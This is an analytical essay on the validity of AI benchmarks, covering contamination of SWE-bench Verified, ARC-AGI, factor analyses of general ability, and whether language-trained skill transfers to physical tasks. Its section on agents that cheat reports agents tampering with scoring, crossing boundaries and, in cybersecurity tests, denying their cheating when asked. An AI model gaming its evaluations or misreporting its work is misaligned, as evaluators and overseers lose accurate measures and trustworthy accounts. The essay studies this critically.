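By early 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the test were to blame. The company had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and it found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a function called "get_annotation". Others checked for features that the description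 didn't ask for.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 hard problems, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If no model could solve any of them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84 per cent, so the leading models were already close to the limit.

Some models did seem to have information that the problem descriptions left out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those are worth 6.2 points on a 500-problem test, slightly more than the top score had gained in six months. In one case, the tests required a setting that the description didn't explicitly mention, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

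OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different companies about every problem. All three could reproduce the original programmers' fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world programming, but its evidence does not fully support this. It showed that models remembered some of the problems and were more likely to solve them as a result, but it did not estimate how many points this added to each score. Faulty tests, meanwhile, lowered scores, so the net error is unknown.

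The line between contamination and legitimate knowledge is also blurry here. A programmer who had worked with the same software for years might remember the new setting too, and an employer would value that. But the score would still be a poor guide to how well the programmer or the model would do on a company's private code.

Bean and colleagues point out that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, because benchmark material is all over the web. They add that researchers keep whatever methods raise scores on a popular test, so those methods gradually become specialised to it.

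OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) report in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that leading models scored roughly 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro at its release, while comparable models scored above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith are deeply sceptical of AI, but they accept that part of the gap exists because the new problems are longer and harder.

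### Agents that cheat

An AI agent can also raise its score by cheating on the task, even if it has not seen any answers. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, which records how often agents cheat during ordinary work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

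The table gives results for eight of the 20 models. The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
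| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The difference between 0.8 and 1.1 per cent is too small to mean much, but a difference as large as that between 1 and 60 per cent could distort rankings as well as scores. Suppose model A solves 70 per cent of a benchmark's tasks and never cheats. Model B solves 60 per cent honestly and gets away with cheating on half of the rest, so it scores 80 per cent and ranks first. Hardt's defence of benchmarks, that rankings hold up even when scores don't, assumes that competing models don't differ in this way.

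We can't tell from Gray Swan's figures how much cheating has inflated any particular benchmark, because careful evaluators may catch and discount it. Cheating rates probably depend on the kind of task. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

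The low rates are encouraging because they suggest that a highly capable agent need not cheat often. But a public honesty ranking also gives developers a new target. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which should prevent memorisation. Developers could still train their models to avoid only the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan describes.

### ARC-AGI, a test designed to resist preparation

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, tried to design a benchmark that developers could not prepare for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data. He thought a better measure would be how efficiently a system learns something new.

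Each puzzle in Chollet's benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle but rely only on basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the movement of objects. The organisers keep the puzzles used for the official score off the web.

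The first version remained hard for AI systems for about five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles, and in 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could already talk fluently about almost anything, solved about 5 per cent. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test, later estimated that the higher score cost about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent for less than $12 a puzzle.

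The Foundation released a second version in March 2025, which kept the same format but used puzzles that combine several rules. Leading models scored below 5 per cent at first. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54 per cent that December, and in February 2026, less than a year after the release, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85 per cent at a cost of around $14 a puzzle.

In March 2026 the third version replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the goal, and reach it without using many more moves than a person would. Leading models scored below 1 per cent at launch. Those scores show that the games were hard, but not whether the test resists targeting, because nobody had had time to target it.

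Judging by the first two versions, the benchmark's design prevented developers from having models memorise the answers, but not from training them on similar puzzles. OpenAI trained o3 on many of the public practice puzzles. In late 2025 the Foundation noticed that Gemini 3's written reasoning matched numbers to the benchmark's colours correctly, although the prompt did not explain the code, so the model's training data probably included many ARC puzzles. Truong and colleagues predicted this kind of specialisation. A model trained on thousands of grid puzzles has less to learn from the next one, so a high score is weaker evidence of quick learning than Chollet intended.

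Still, preparation is unlikely to explain the whole rise. People had been building special programs for ARC since 2020, motivated by prize money, but the big jump came from a general-purpose model with a new way of reasoning that also helped it with mathematics and programming. The fall in cost per puzzle also suggests that ability has risen, although it reflects the computation used, and Chollet's idea of efficiency is about how much experience a system needs.

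Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI among the expert-made benchmarks that stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. But scores on its first two versions have reached 85 to 90 per cent, so that description may already be out of date. Its organisers keep replacing it with new versions, which has been a better defence against saturation and is the remedy Truong and colleagues recommended.

### Problems nobody had solved

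A system can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also checked and confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version that followed five days later.

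Most of the problems that affect benchmarks do not apply to this result. No proof existed for a developer to leak, no AI company chose the problem to suit its models, and people outside the company ran the checks. Fluency did not help, because Lean rejects any argument with a gap, however well written. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem earlier in the year had already provided similar evidence.

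At least some of the rise in mathematics scores reflected a rise in ability. Contamination could have given a model a high score on the AIME, but could not have led it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who argues that benchmark progress was mostly an illusion has to explain why systems whose scores were rising also began to solve famous open problems.

However, the proof can't replace a benchmark. Alpöge guided the approach until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the proof shows what a strong mathematician and an AI system achieved together. Companies also have little reason to announce the problems their systems fail to solve. A benchmark score counts failures as well as successes, so it gives some idea of how reliable a system is, whereas a single success shows only what the system can do at its best. Exact checking is also rare outside mathematics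 and parts of computing, so the proof is very weak evidence about whether a model's score on a medical or legal benchmark is sound.

### Can a fixed test show adaptation?

Landgrebe and Smith have argued since 2022 that general intelligence in machines is mathematically impossible. In their view, human intelligence comes from a complex system (a person in a natural and social environment) whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture well enough to reproduce. In their October 2026 paper they also make a narrower argument about benchmarks, which does not depend on general AI being impossible.

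They point out that a static benchmark is a fixed sample of tasks from a fixed source. If a model does well on it, statistical theory gives reason to expect similar results on more tasks from that source, but no guarantee for tasks from elsewhere. A high score therefore can't show that the model will adapt when conditions change. They regard contamination as the extreme case, because a contaminated test may not even contain tasks of the same kind that are new to the model.

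Landgrebe and Smith base their larger argument on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all possible outcomes, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win followed by a loss leaves the player with 90 per cent of the original sum, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 130 times the starting sum, while the typical player has about half of 1 per cent of it left. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human environments are also non-ergodic, so a system trained on past data can't be relied on in them.

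The gamble doesn't support that conclusion. Its odds never change, so a system could learn them from past rounds and correctly predict that most players will end up poor. Learning from the past becomes unreliable when the odds themselves change, but a process can be non-ergodic even if its odds stay fixed. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that real complex systems are less simple than the gamble. But to prove that a system will fail, rather than that its success isn't guaranteed, they still need to show that real-world conditions always change in ways no system could learn to handle.

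They also predict that if evaluators used constantly renewed material that developers could not optimise for, the results would show that machines can't cope with sequences of text absent from their training data. Taken literally, this was soon contradicted. No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge and Claude produced one six weeks after the date on the paper.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that their claim isn't about environments like mathematics. They distinguish complex systems from those that explicit equations can describe, and the rules of Lean don't change during a proof. That seems fair, but it makes their claim much narrower. It would then allow that machines can go far beyond their training material wherever the rules stay fixed, and the dispute would be about places where the rules shift, such as a long negotiation or a hospital ward during an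 epidemic. Neither a static benchmark nor a theorem can settle it. The games in the third version of ARC-AGI come closer because a player has to discover each game's rules, but they are still small and closed.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that a flawed test of an ability doesn't show that the ability is absent, and that models continue to make more modest progress on tests that resist contamination. In their view, the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence but are not evidence that it is impossible. That is about right for the benchmarks they discuss, but their audits don't cover the kind of evidence that the mathematical results provide.

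### Rank, level and general ability

People use a score to conclude that one model is better than another, that a model has reached a certain level, or that it has a general ability such as reasoning. The evidence supports some of these conclusions much better than others.

Rankings are most trustworthy when models are far apart. If one model solves 80 per cent of a programming benchmark and another solves 20, leaked answers and faulty tests are unlikely to explain the whole difference, provided neither model cheats much. Among the leaders, a gap of two points could easily arise by chance, or because one model had seen more of the questions or cheated more. Customers and journalists tend to care most about the leaders, but most benchmark designers in Bean and colleagues' review did no statistical test to check whether such a gap could be due to chance.

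A model's level of ability is harder to establish. Solving 80 per cent of SWE-bench Verified never meant that a model could fix 80 per cent of the faults in a company's software, and the audit showed that the figure was unreliable even for the benchmark's own problems. A score can support a claim about level if the questions are new, the marking is correct and the tasks resemble the ones people care about, but few benchmarks meet all three conditions for long.

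The best evidence on general abilities comes from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), in which Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They expected two reasoning tests to rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test would, if reasoning and knowledge are different abilities and the tests measure them properly. But the rankings often agreed about as well across the two abilities as within them. On individual questions, a statistical model that gave each AI system a single ability predicted its right and wrong answers about as well as one that gave it separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge.

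The labels were sometimes misleading. One popular test of social bias includes a question about which of two people, Maria or John, is strong, given only that they often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on this test correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than on other tests of bias.

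Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model turns down harmful requests), a shared marking method predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. Tests that use a language model as the judge formed their own group. Landgrebe and Smith cite findings that such judges favour longer answers and superficial signs of authority, such as citations. These tests may therefore agree partly because they all reward sounding expert, which would mean that fluency affects the score even when the test is supposed to measure something else.

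Separate labels can still be meaningful. Tests of "over-refusal", designed to catch models that turn down harmless requests, ranked models in almost the opposite order from tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. A new test can evidently measure something existing tests miss if its designers know exactly what they are looking for.

A single underlying ability would produce the overlap between reasoning and knowledge, so the overlap could be read as support for general machine intelligence. Desai and colleagues agree that such an ability may drive performance across many benchmarks, and they did not try to remove its effect. But their open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, a gap so wide that the large models will tend to beat the small ones at nearly everything. Rankings of the five best models might vary much more from test to test. Their capability benchmarks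 also covered only knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarisation, so even a strong common factor would be a general ability to handle text.

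## Does skill gained through language extend to other kinds of intelligence?

The harm from pursuing language alone depends on how much of the resulting skill transfers to other tasks. In the earlier example of a developer with one unit of effort, a narrow target did no harm once about two-fifths of the effort carried over to other abilities. Text-based tests can't measure the real share, because the other abilities include seeing, moving and navigating physical spaces.

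### Language and thought in people

In people, language and reasoning depend on largely separate parts of the brain. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and two colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). When someone reads or listens, a network of areas becomes active, usually on the left side of the brain. These areas respond weakly or not at all when the same person does sums, solves logic puzzles or works out what somebody else believes.

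Strokes provide more direct evidence. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all ability to produce or understand language, yet some can still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about causes. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia who could subtract numbers in either order but could not reliably understand sentences in which only word order shows who did what to whom. Conversely, some people with serious intellectual disabilities speak fluently.

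These adults learnt to reason while they still had language, so their cases don't show that reasoning could have developed without it. *Language may indeed influence thought* cites considerable evidence that language helps children grasp the concept of belief. Verbs such as "think" and "know" may help, and so may arguments and stories, which make a child consider another person's point of view.

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied the distinction between language and thought to AI. They separated formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to do things in the world and draws on reasoning, factual knowledge and social understanding. They judged that language models had largely mastered formal competence but that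 their functional competence was patchy, and they warned against treating a model's good prose as evidence that it thinks well.

The warning is sound, but the assessment of models is now out of date. We also can't infer much from the brain evidence about what a machine can learn from text. Writing contains the results of reasoning as well as grammar, so a system that learns to predict proofs might acquire some ability to reason, whether or not people use the same brain areas for language and reasoning.

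### Skills that come apart in other species

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single general factor typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. So we have some reason to expect a person who talks intelligently to be good at other things. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues, 2020) argues that we shouldn't expect the same of other species.

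Dogs, for example, communicate exceptionally well with people, but wolves are better at using cause and effect to find hidden food, and dogs cooperate poorly with one another. New Caledonian crows make elaborate tools, but so far they have done no better than other members of the crow family at dropping stones into water to raise a floating reward, and they don't seem especially good at learning from each other. Chimpanzees can tell what a rival has seen, but orangutans, which live mostly alone, do better on tests of self-control. Some nutcrackers can remember more than 100 places where they hid food several months earlier.

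Bräuer and colleagues attribute these profiles to what each species had to do to survive. They don't deny that skills sometimes cluster in animals, and Krakauer mentions evidence of a general factor in mice. A species' profile can also differ from the pattern among its individuals. Dogs as a species could be weak at physical problems even if the dogs that are best at them are also the best at social ones.

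*Generative Grammar*, a paper on how language relates to thought, adds that several species form complex mental representations without human language. Intelligence therefore doesn't require language, which supports Crosby's complaint that the Turing test is wrong to start there. But animals can't show whether skill gained through language extends to other kinds of intelligence, because no animal started with language.

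### One general factor?

Researchers use factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for human tests, to look for general ability in AI systems. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats benchmarks as test items and models as test-takers, and says that this analogy is mathematical, not cognitive. The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest, a single number for each model, its score on a general factor, can predict most of the table. The share of variance the factor explains is roughly how much of the difference between models' results one could predict from that score.

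The share depends partly on the number of benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component (the weighted sum of scores that explains the most) accounts for

r + (1−r)/k

of the variance, where k is the number of benchmarks. Five completely unrelated benchmarks would therefore still give 20 per cent, and twelve would give 8 per cent.

Three studies found a dominant general factor in benchmark scores. Krakauer used five popular benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used 12 from the leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used ten from the same firm.

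Broader or less common tests gave weaker results. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a mix of tests that includes video and computer use. Navasardyan and Davtyan's *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) collects tests of spatial and robot-related skills for models that accept images. *CogBattery*, by Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), converts 13 tasks from human psychology into text.

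| Tests | Models | Variance explained by the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding | 19 | 90% |
| 12 leaderboard benchmarks, all in text | 96 (counting different settings of one model separately) | 79% |
| 10 leaderboard benchmarks | 156 | 75% |
| 12 spatial and robot-related benchmarks | 51 | 55% |
| A broad mix, including video and computer use | Models with at least 8 scores | About half |
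| 13 psychological tasks in text | 54 | 39% |

The general factor is clearly real in the sense that it describes the scores well. It is weakest on the tests that least resemble the ones developers usually advertise. However, Hou and colleagues tested only open models, some of them very small, so the rows differ in the models tested as well as the tests used.

Researchers agree less about what else the benchmarks measure. Zhu notes that earlier studies found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60, and that the number depends on the counting rule as much as on the data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the largest factor in the three-factor study was comprehension, which rose steeply with a model's size. Zhu's usual counting rule gave only one factor. But Zhu also hid the scores on benchmarks of paid professional work, one benchmark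 at a time, and predicted them from the other benchmarks. Three factors gave slightly better predictions than one, at least with the simple statistical models that fitted best.

Improving one ability may even weaken another. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. General ability rose with model size, but skill at following instructions depended mostly on how developers tuned a model after its initial training. Some of the tuning associated with better instruction-following was also associated with worse results on "soft reasoning", which involves drawing conclusions from stories. Hardy and colleagues present this only as a potential trade-off because they observed models that other people had trained.

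### Why a general factor can't settle the matter

Benchmark scores could rise together because developers spend more on every skill at once, even if training one skill doesn't improve the others. Similarly, countries that win many Olympic medals in swimming also tend to win many in athletics, because large, rich countries can pay for coaches in both. Nobody would expect a country to produce faster runners by building swimming pools, even though a general factor would describe the medal table well.

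Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce almost the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, skill transfers strongly between tasks that seem unrelated because one underlying ability governs them all, so raising that ability improves everything. In the "contingent" world, transfer is weak, so developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want them all.

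Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which a colleague recognised as "Claude". Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it because they were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the other skills had not improved to match. However, the component was only borderline significant, and Claude's later part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified, suggests that the gap in mathematics didn't last. Outsiders can't tell whether it closed through transfer or through extra work on mathematics.

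Comparing old models with new ones also inflates the general factor, because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend in release dates, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. A similar adjustment reduced the leading factor in Zhu's data by about 15 points. Much of the general factor remains in both cases, so age differences explain only part of it. Krakauer also reports a fall to 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived, but that figure comes from only four models.

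Most of these tests are in text, and a factor can't describe abilities that no test in the set measures. Zhu's leaderboard had one benchmark with images, but it was left out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. Epoch AI found that benchmarks from different categories ranked models nearly as similarly (median correlation 0.68) as benchmarks from the same category did (0.79). But its named categories were mathematics, coding and reasoning, which people do largely with written symbols.

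### A profile of ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental skills. They build an ability profile from ten broad abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading theory of human intelligence, and score each ability separately out of ten points.

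| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Critics of using language as a target would predict this imbalance. The gain in reasoning is encouraging for their opponents, but the gains in vision and hearing are harder to interpret because developers had added images and sound to the training.

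The profile leaves out physical skills such as handling objects, so it can't be used to answer Crosby. It also describes models that are at least a year old, and its low score for reasoning about new problems is an especially poor guide to systems that have since solved famous open problems. The zero for storing memories reflects the models' design as well as their ability. GPT-5 did not update its parameters with what it learnt from a user, so it could keep new knowledge only by using outside notes.

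### Spatial tasks in words and pictures

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 the same kinds of puzzle in text and in images. In one puzzle, the model opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. A good player avoids boxes that can't contain the token. The models could see a full record of their earlier moves, so they didn't have to remember them.

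The models did significantly better in text. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when the same images came with a written description that added no new information. The format made no significant difference for the 11 people who tried the task. In puzzles where the goal is to find the missing piece of a pattern, pictures were easier than symbols for people but harder for the models.

The written version of the box task identifies each box by a number, so a model can solve it by keeping a list, without tracking where the boxes are. The high text scores are therefore good evidence of careful bookkeeping and much weaker evidence of spatial ability. This makes it harder to conclude from them that models can reason about space once a scene is put into words, and that their weakness is in seeing.

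Navasardyan and Davtyan's audit is more favourable to transfer. Their 12 benchmarks test whether models can point to free space in a picture, combine several views of a room or judge what a robot could grasp. The first component of these scores correlated at 0.95 with a measure of general ability that they derived from nine other language and vision benchmarks. Even MMLU-Pro, a text test of academic knowledge, correlated at 0.87 with the first component, though across only 16 models.

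Removing general ability from the scores cut the average correlation between the physical benchmarks by about half, from 0.49 to 0.25. Some skills, such as pointing, remained distinct. Specialised training also made a large difference. In a ranking based on four of the benchmarks, a small Tencent model built for robotics came sixth, one place ahead of Google's much more general Gemini 3.0 Pro. Every model in the audit accepts images, so it is impossible to tell from the results what the models learnt from text and what they learnt from pictures. None of the benchmarks involves moving a real robot.

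### Animal tests and robots

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues tested language models in the Animal-AI arena. The models received pictures of the arena and replied with simple written commands to move or turn. They completed some of the tasks without special training, but human children did better, especially on the more complex tasks. This is a fair test of the abilities Crosby cares about, but it is weak evidence about what models can do now because the models tested date from 2024.

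More recent results suggest that general-purpose models have improved a good deal at controlling bodies. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This counts against the view that training centred on language can produce only talk. However, the model still failed in 39 episodes, and a simulation leaves out many of the difficulties of real objects, such as worn parts and slippery surfaces.

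Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in the same month. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. That rate isn't comparable with the 61 per cent, because a factory robot repeats one job under fairly controlled conditions, and Google built its models for robots. The factory result shows what a developer can achieve by adding training for physical work to a general model, but not how much of that success came from language.

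### What did language contribute?

GPT-2 learnt only from text, so testing it on other tasks can isolate the effect of language. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Kevin Lu and colleagues trained only about 0.1 per cent of its parameters on new tasks, such as classifying small pictures and predicting how proteins fold, and froze the others. The model reached about 72 per cent accuracy on the pictures of CIFAR-10, roughly the same as a similar network trained fully on those pictures. A frozen network with random parameters did clearly worse, so something GPT-2 had learnt from text was useful for pictures. But networks designed for images get more than 98 per cent, so text was a poor substitute for training on images.

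In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Jack Merullo and colleagues connected a language model to a separate image network by training only a simple mathematical conversion between them, leaving both networks unchanged. The language model could then describe pictures, though it still relied on the image network to process them. When the image network had been trained without text, the descriptions often identified the general kind of thing but got the details wrong. This suggests that training on text had given the language model concepts arranged somewhat like those of a system trained on images.

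The clearest evidence on physical action comes from *RT-2* (2023), in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a model on web text and images and then on recordings of a robot arm. The model wrote out the arm's movements as strings of numbers, much as it would write a sentence. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier robot model without the web training. A version trained from scratch on the robot recordings alone did very badly. The web training let the robot follow requests that the recordings didn't cover, such as picking out the extinct animal from a group of toys that included a dinosaur.

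However, the robot did not learn any new movements from the web. Web data enabled it to connect the word "extinct" with the dinosaur, but it learned how to pick things up only from the recordings. Transfer seems to have been strong for deciding what to do and weak or absent for the physical skill. If that holds generally, a single figure for how much carries over is misleading, because the share could be large for planning a meal and close to zero for chopping an onion.

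### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language is the wrong foundation for machine intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes systems built around a world model, which predicts how a situation would change if the system took a particular action. A system with a good world model could plan by comparing the likely results of different actions before trying any.

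LeCun argues that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence, because a small child takes in as much data through sight in four years as a large language model gets from its training text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. The model's training text comes to about the same amount, which is more than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes.

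Comparing visual data with text by number of bytes is misleading, because consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical and a byte of text probably carries much more new information. LeCun replies that a system learns about the world from this kind of repetition. But people who are blind from birth receive almost none of the visual data and still become intelligent, which suggests that the total number of bytes isn't what matters. They do move, touch and hear, so a mind may still need some contact with a physical world.

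LeCun has also argued that a model which writes one word at a time will drift into error. This has not held up well as a prediction, since AI agents now finish long programming tasks and Claude helped to produce a proof with millions of lines. If each word had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the answer, a 1,000-word answer would come out right only 37 per cent of the time. But the chances aren't independent. A model can notice a mistake and go back, and a proof checker can reject a bad step.

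Others reply that models can build a world model from sequences of symbols. *Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's internal activity came to represent the positions of the pieces, and when the researchers altered this activity, the network changed its moves to suit the altered board.

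Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less reassuring result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained a network on taxi routes through New York, and it gave nearly perfect directions. But the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads, and when they closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67 per cent. A model can therefore predict very well in ordinary conditions without having learnt the map. This gives some support to LeCun, though results from a small network trained only on routes may not apply to a large one trained on much else.

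LeCun's alternative has also produced results. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learnt from more than a million hours of video by predicting a simplified summary of what was missing rather than every detail. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan a robot arm's movements in laboratories that weren't in its training data, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65 to 80 per cent of the time. A model can therefore gain physical skill without starting from language. But these tasks were simple, and RT-2, which was built on a model trained on text and images, had already done comparable ones.

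### Sutton's case for experience

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards by trial and error. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver argue that AI has nearly exhausted what it can learn from human data. They want agents to learn over long periods from the results of their own actions, with rewards from the environment rather than from a person's opinion of an answer.

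In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year, Sutton objected that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He argued that a system that only imitates has no goal in the world, so it cannot learn from what happens there that it was wrong.

In Go, human examples were useful at first but turned out not to be necessary. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play without human examples and beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

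Go is unusually well suited to learning by trial and error alone, because a computer can play millions of games against itself at no risk. A robot learning to cook from random movements could damage its surroundings, and it could not practise nearly as often. Patel replied to Sutton that imitation and experience work together, since a model already trained on human knowledge can learn from rewards much faster. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, improved at mathematics through trial and error, but it started from a model trained on text. Without that training, it might never have produced a correct answer to reward.

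Accepting this reply means accepting part of Sutton's point. If developers need rewards from checkable tasks to turn a fluent model into a good reasoner, then some of the ability that people credit to language came from experience. The reply is less convincing about learning after release. A person who starts a new job improves for months, whereas most models stop changing once their training ends. Sutton regards this as a basic fault that bigger models won't fix. Developers can work around it with written notes and frequent new versions, but nobody has yet shown how fully these can make up for it.

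LeCun could accept that text teaches a system a great deal, so long as it can't supply the physical understanding he cares about, and Sutton could accept it as a start. They disagree with most developers about what comes first, and the evidence doesn't decisively favour either side. The best robot results so far come from systems that combine text, images, video and recorded actions. People have also spent much more money on language models than on the alternatives, so comparing today's systems isn't a fair test of the ideas.

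### Is a human profile the right standard?

Critics who call an AI system lopsided are usually comparing it with a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think this is a mistake. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They call human intelligence "familiar" and say AI is likely to be "strange", combining superhuman ability at some tasks with failures that few people would make.

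When Hou and colleagues asked for lists of nine digits in the original order, models got 75 per cent of the lists right and people got 33 per cent. For lists of three digits in reverse order, models got 61 per cent right and people got 96 per cent. The digits stayed visible to the models, so this wasn't a fair comparison of memory. But an ordinary person who could repeat nine digits wouldn't struggle to reverse three.

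Chilson and Schwitzgebel also deny that anyone can rank all minds on one scale without making arbitrary choices. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, gave ten abilities equal weight, which put GPT-5's total at 57 per cent. That total would rise to 66 per cent if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double, and fall to 50 if they each counted half as much. The theory of human intelligence doesn't establish which weights are right for a machine, and apes would do badly on reading and writing whatever the weights.

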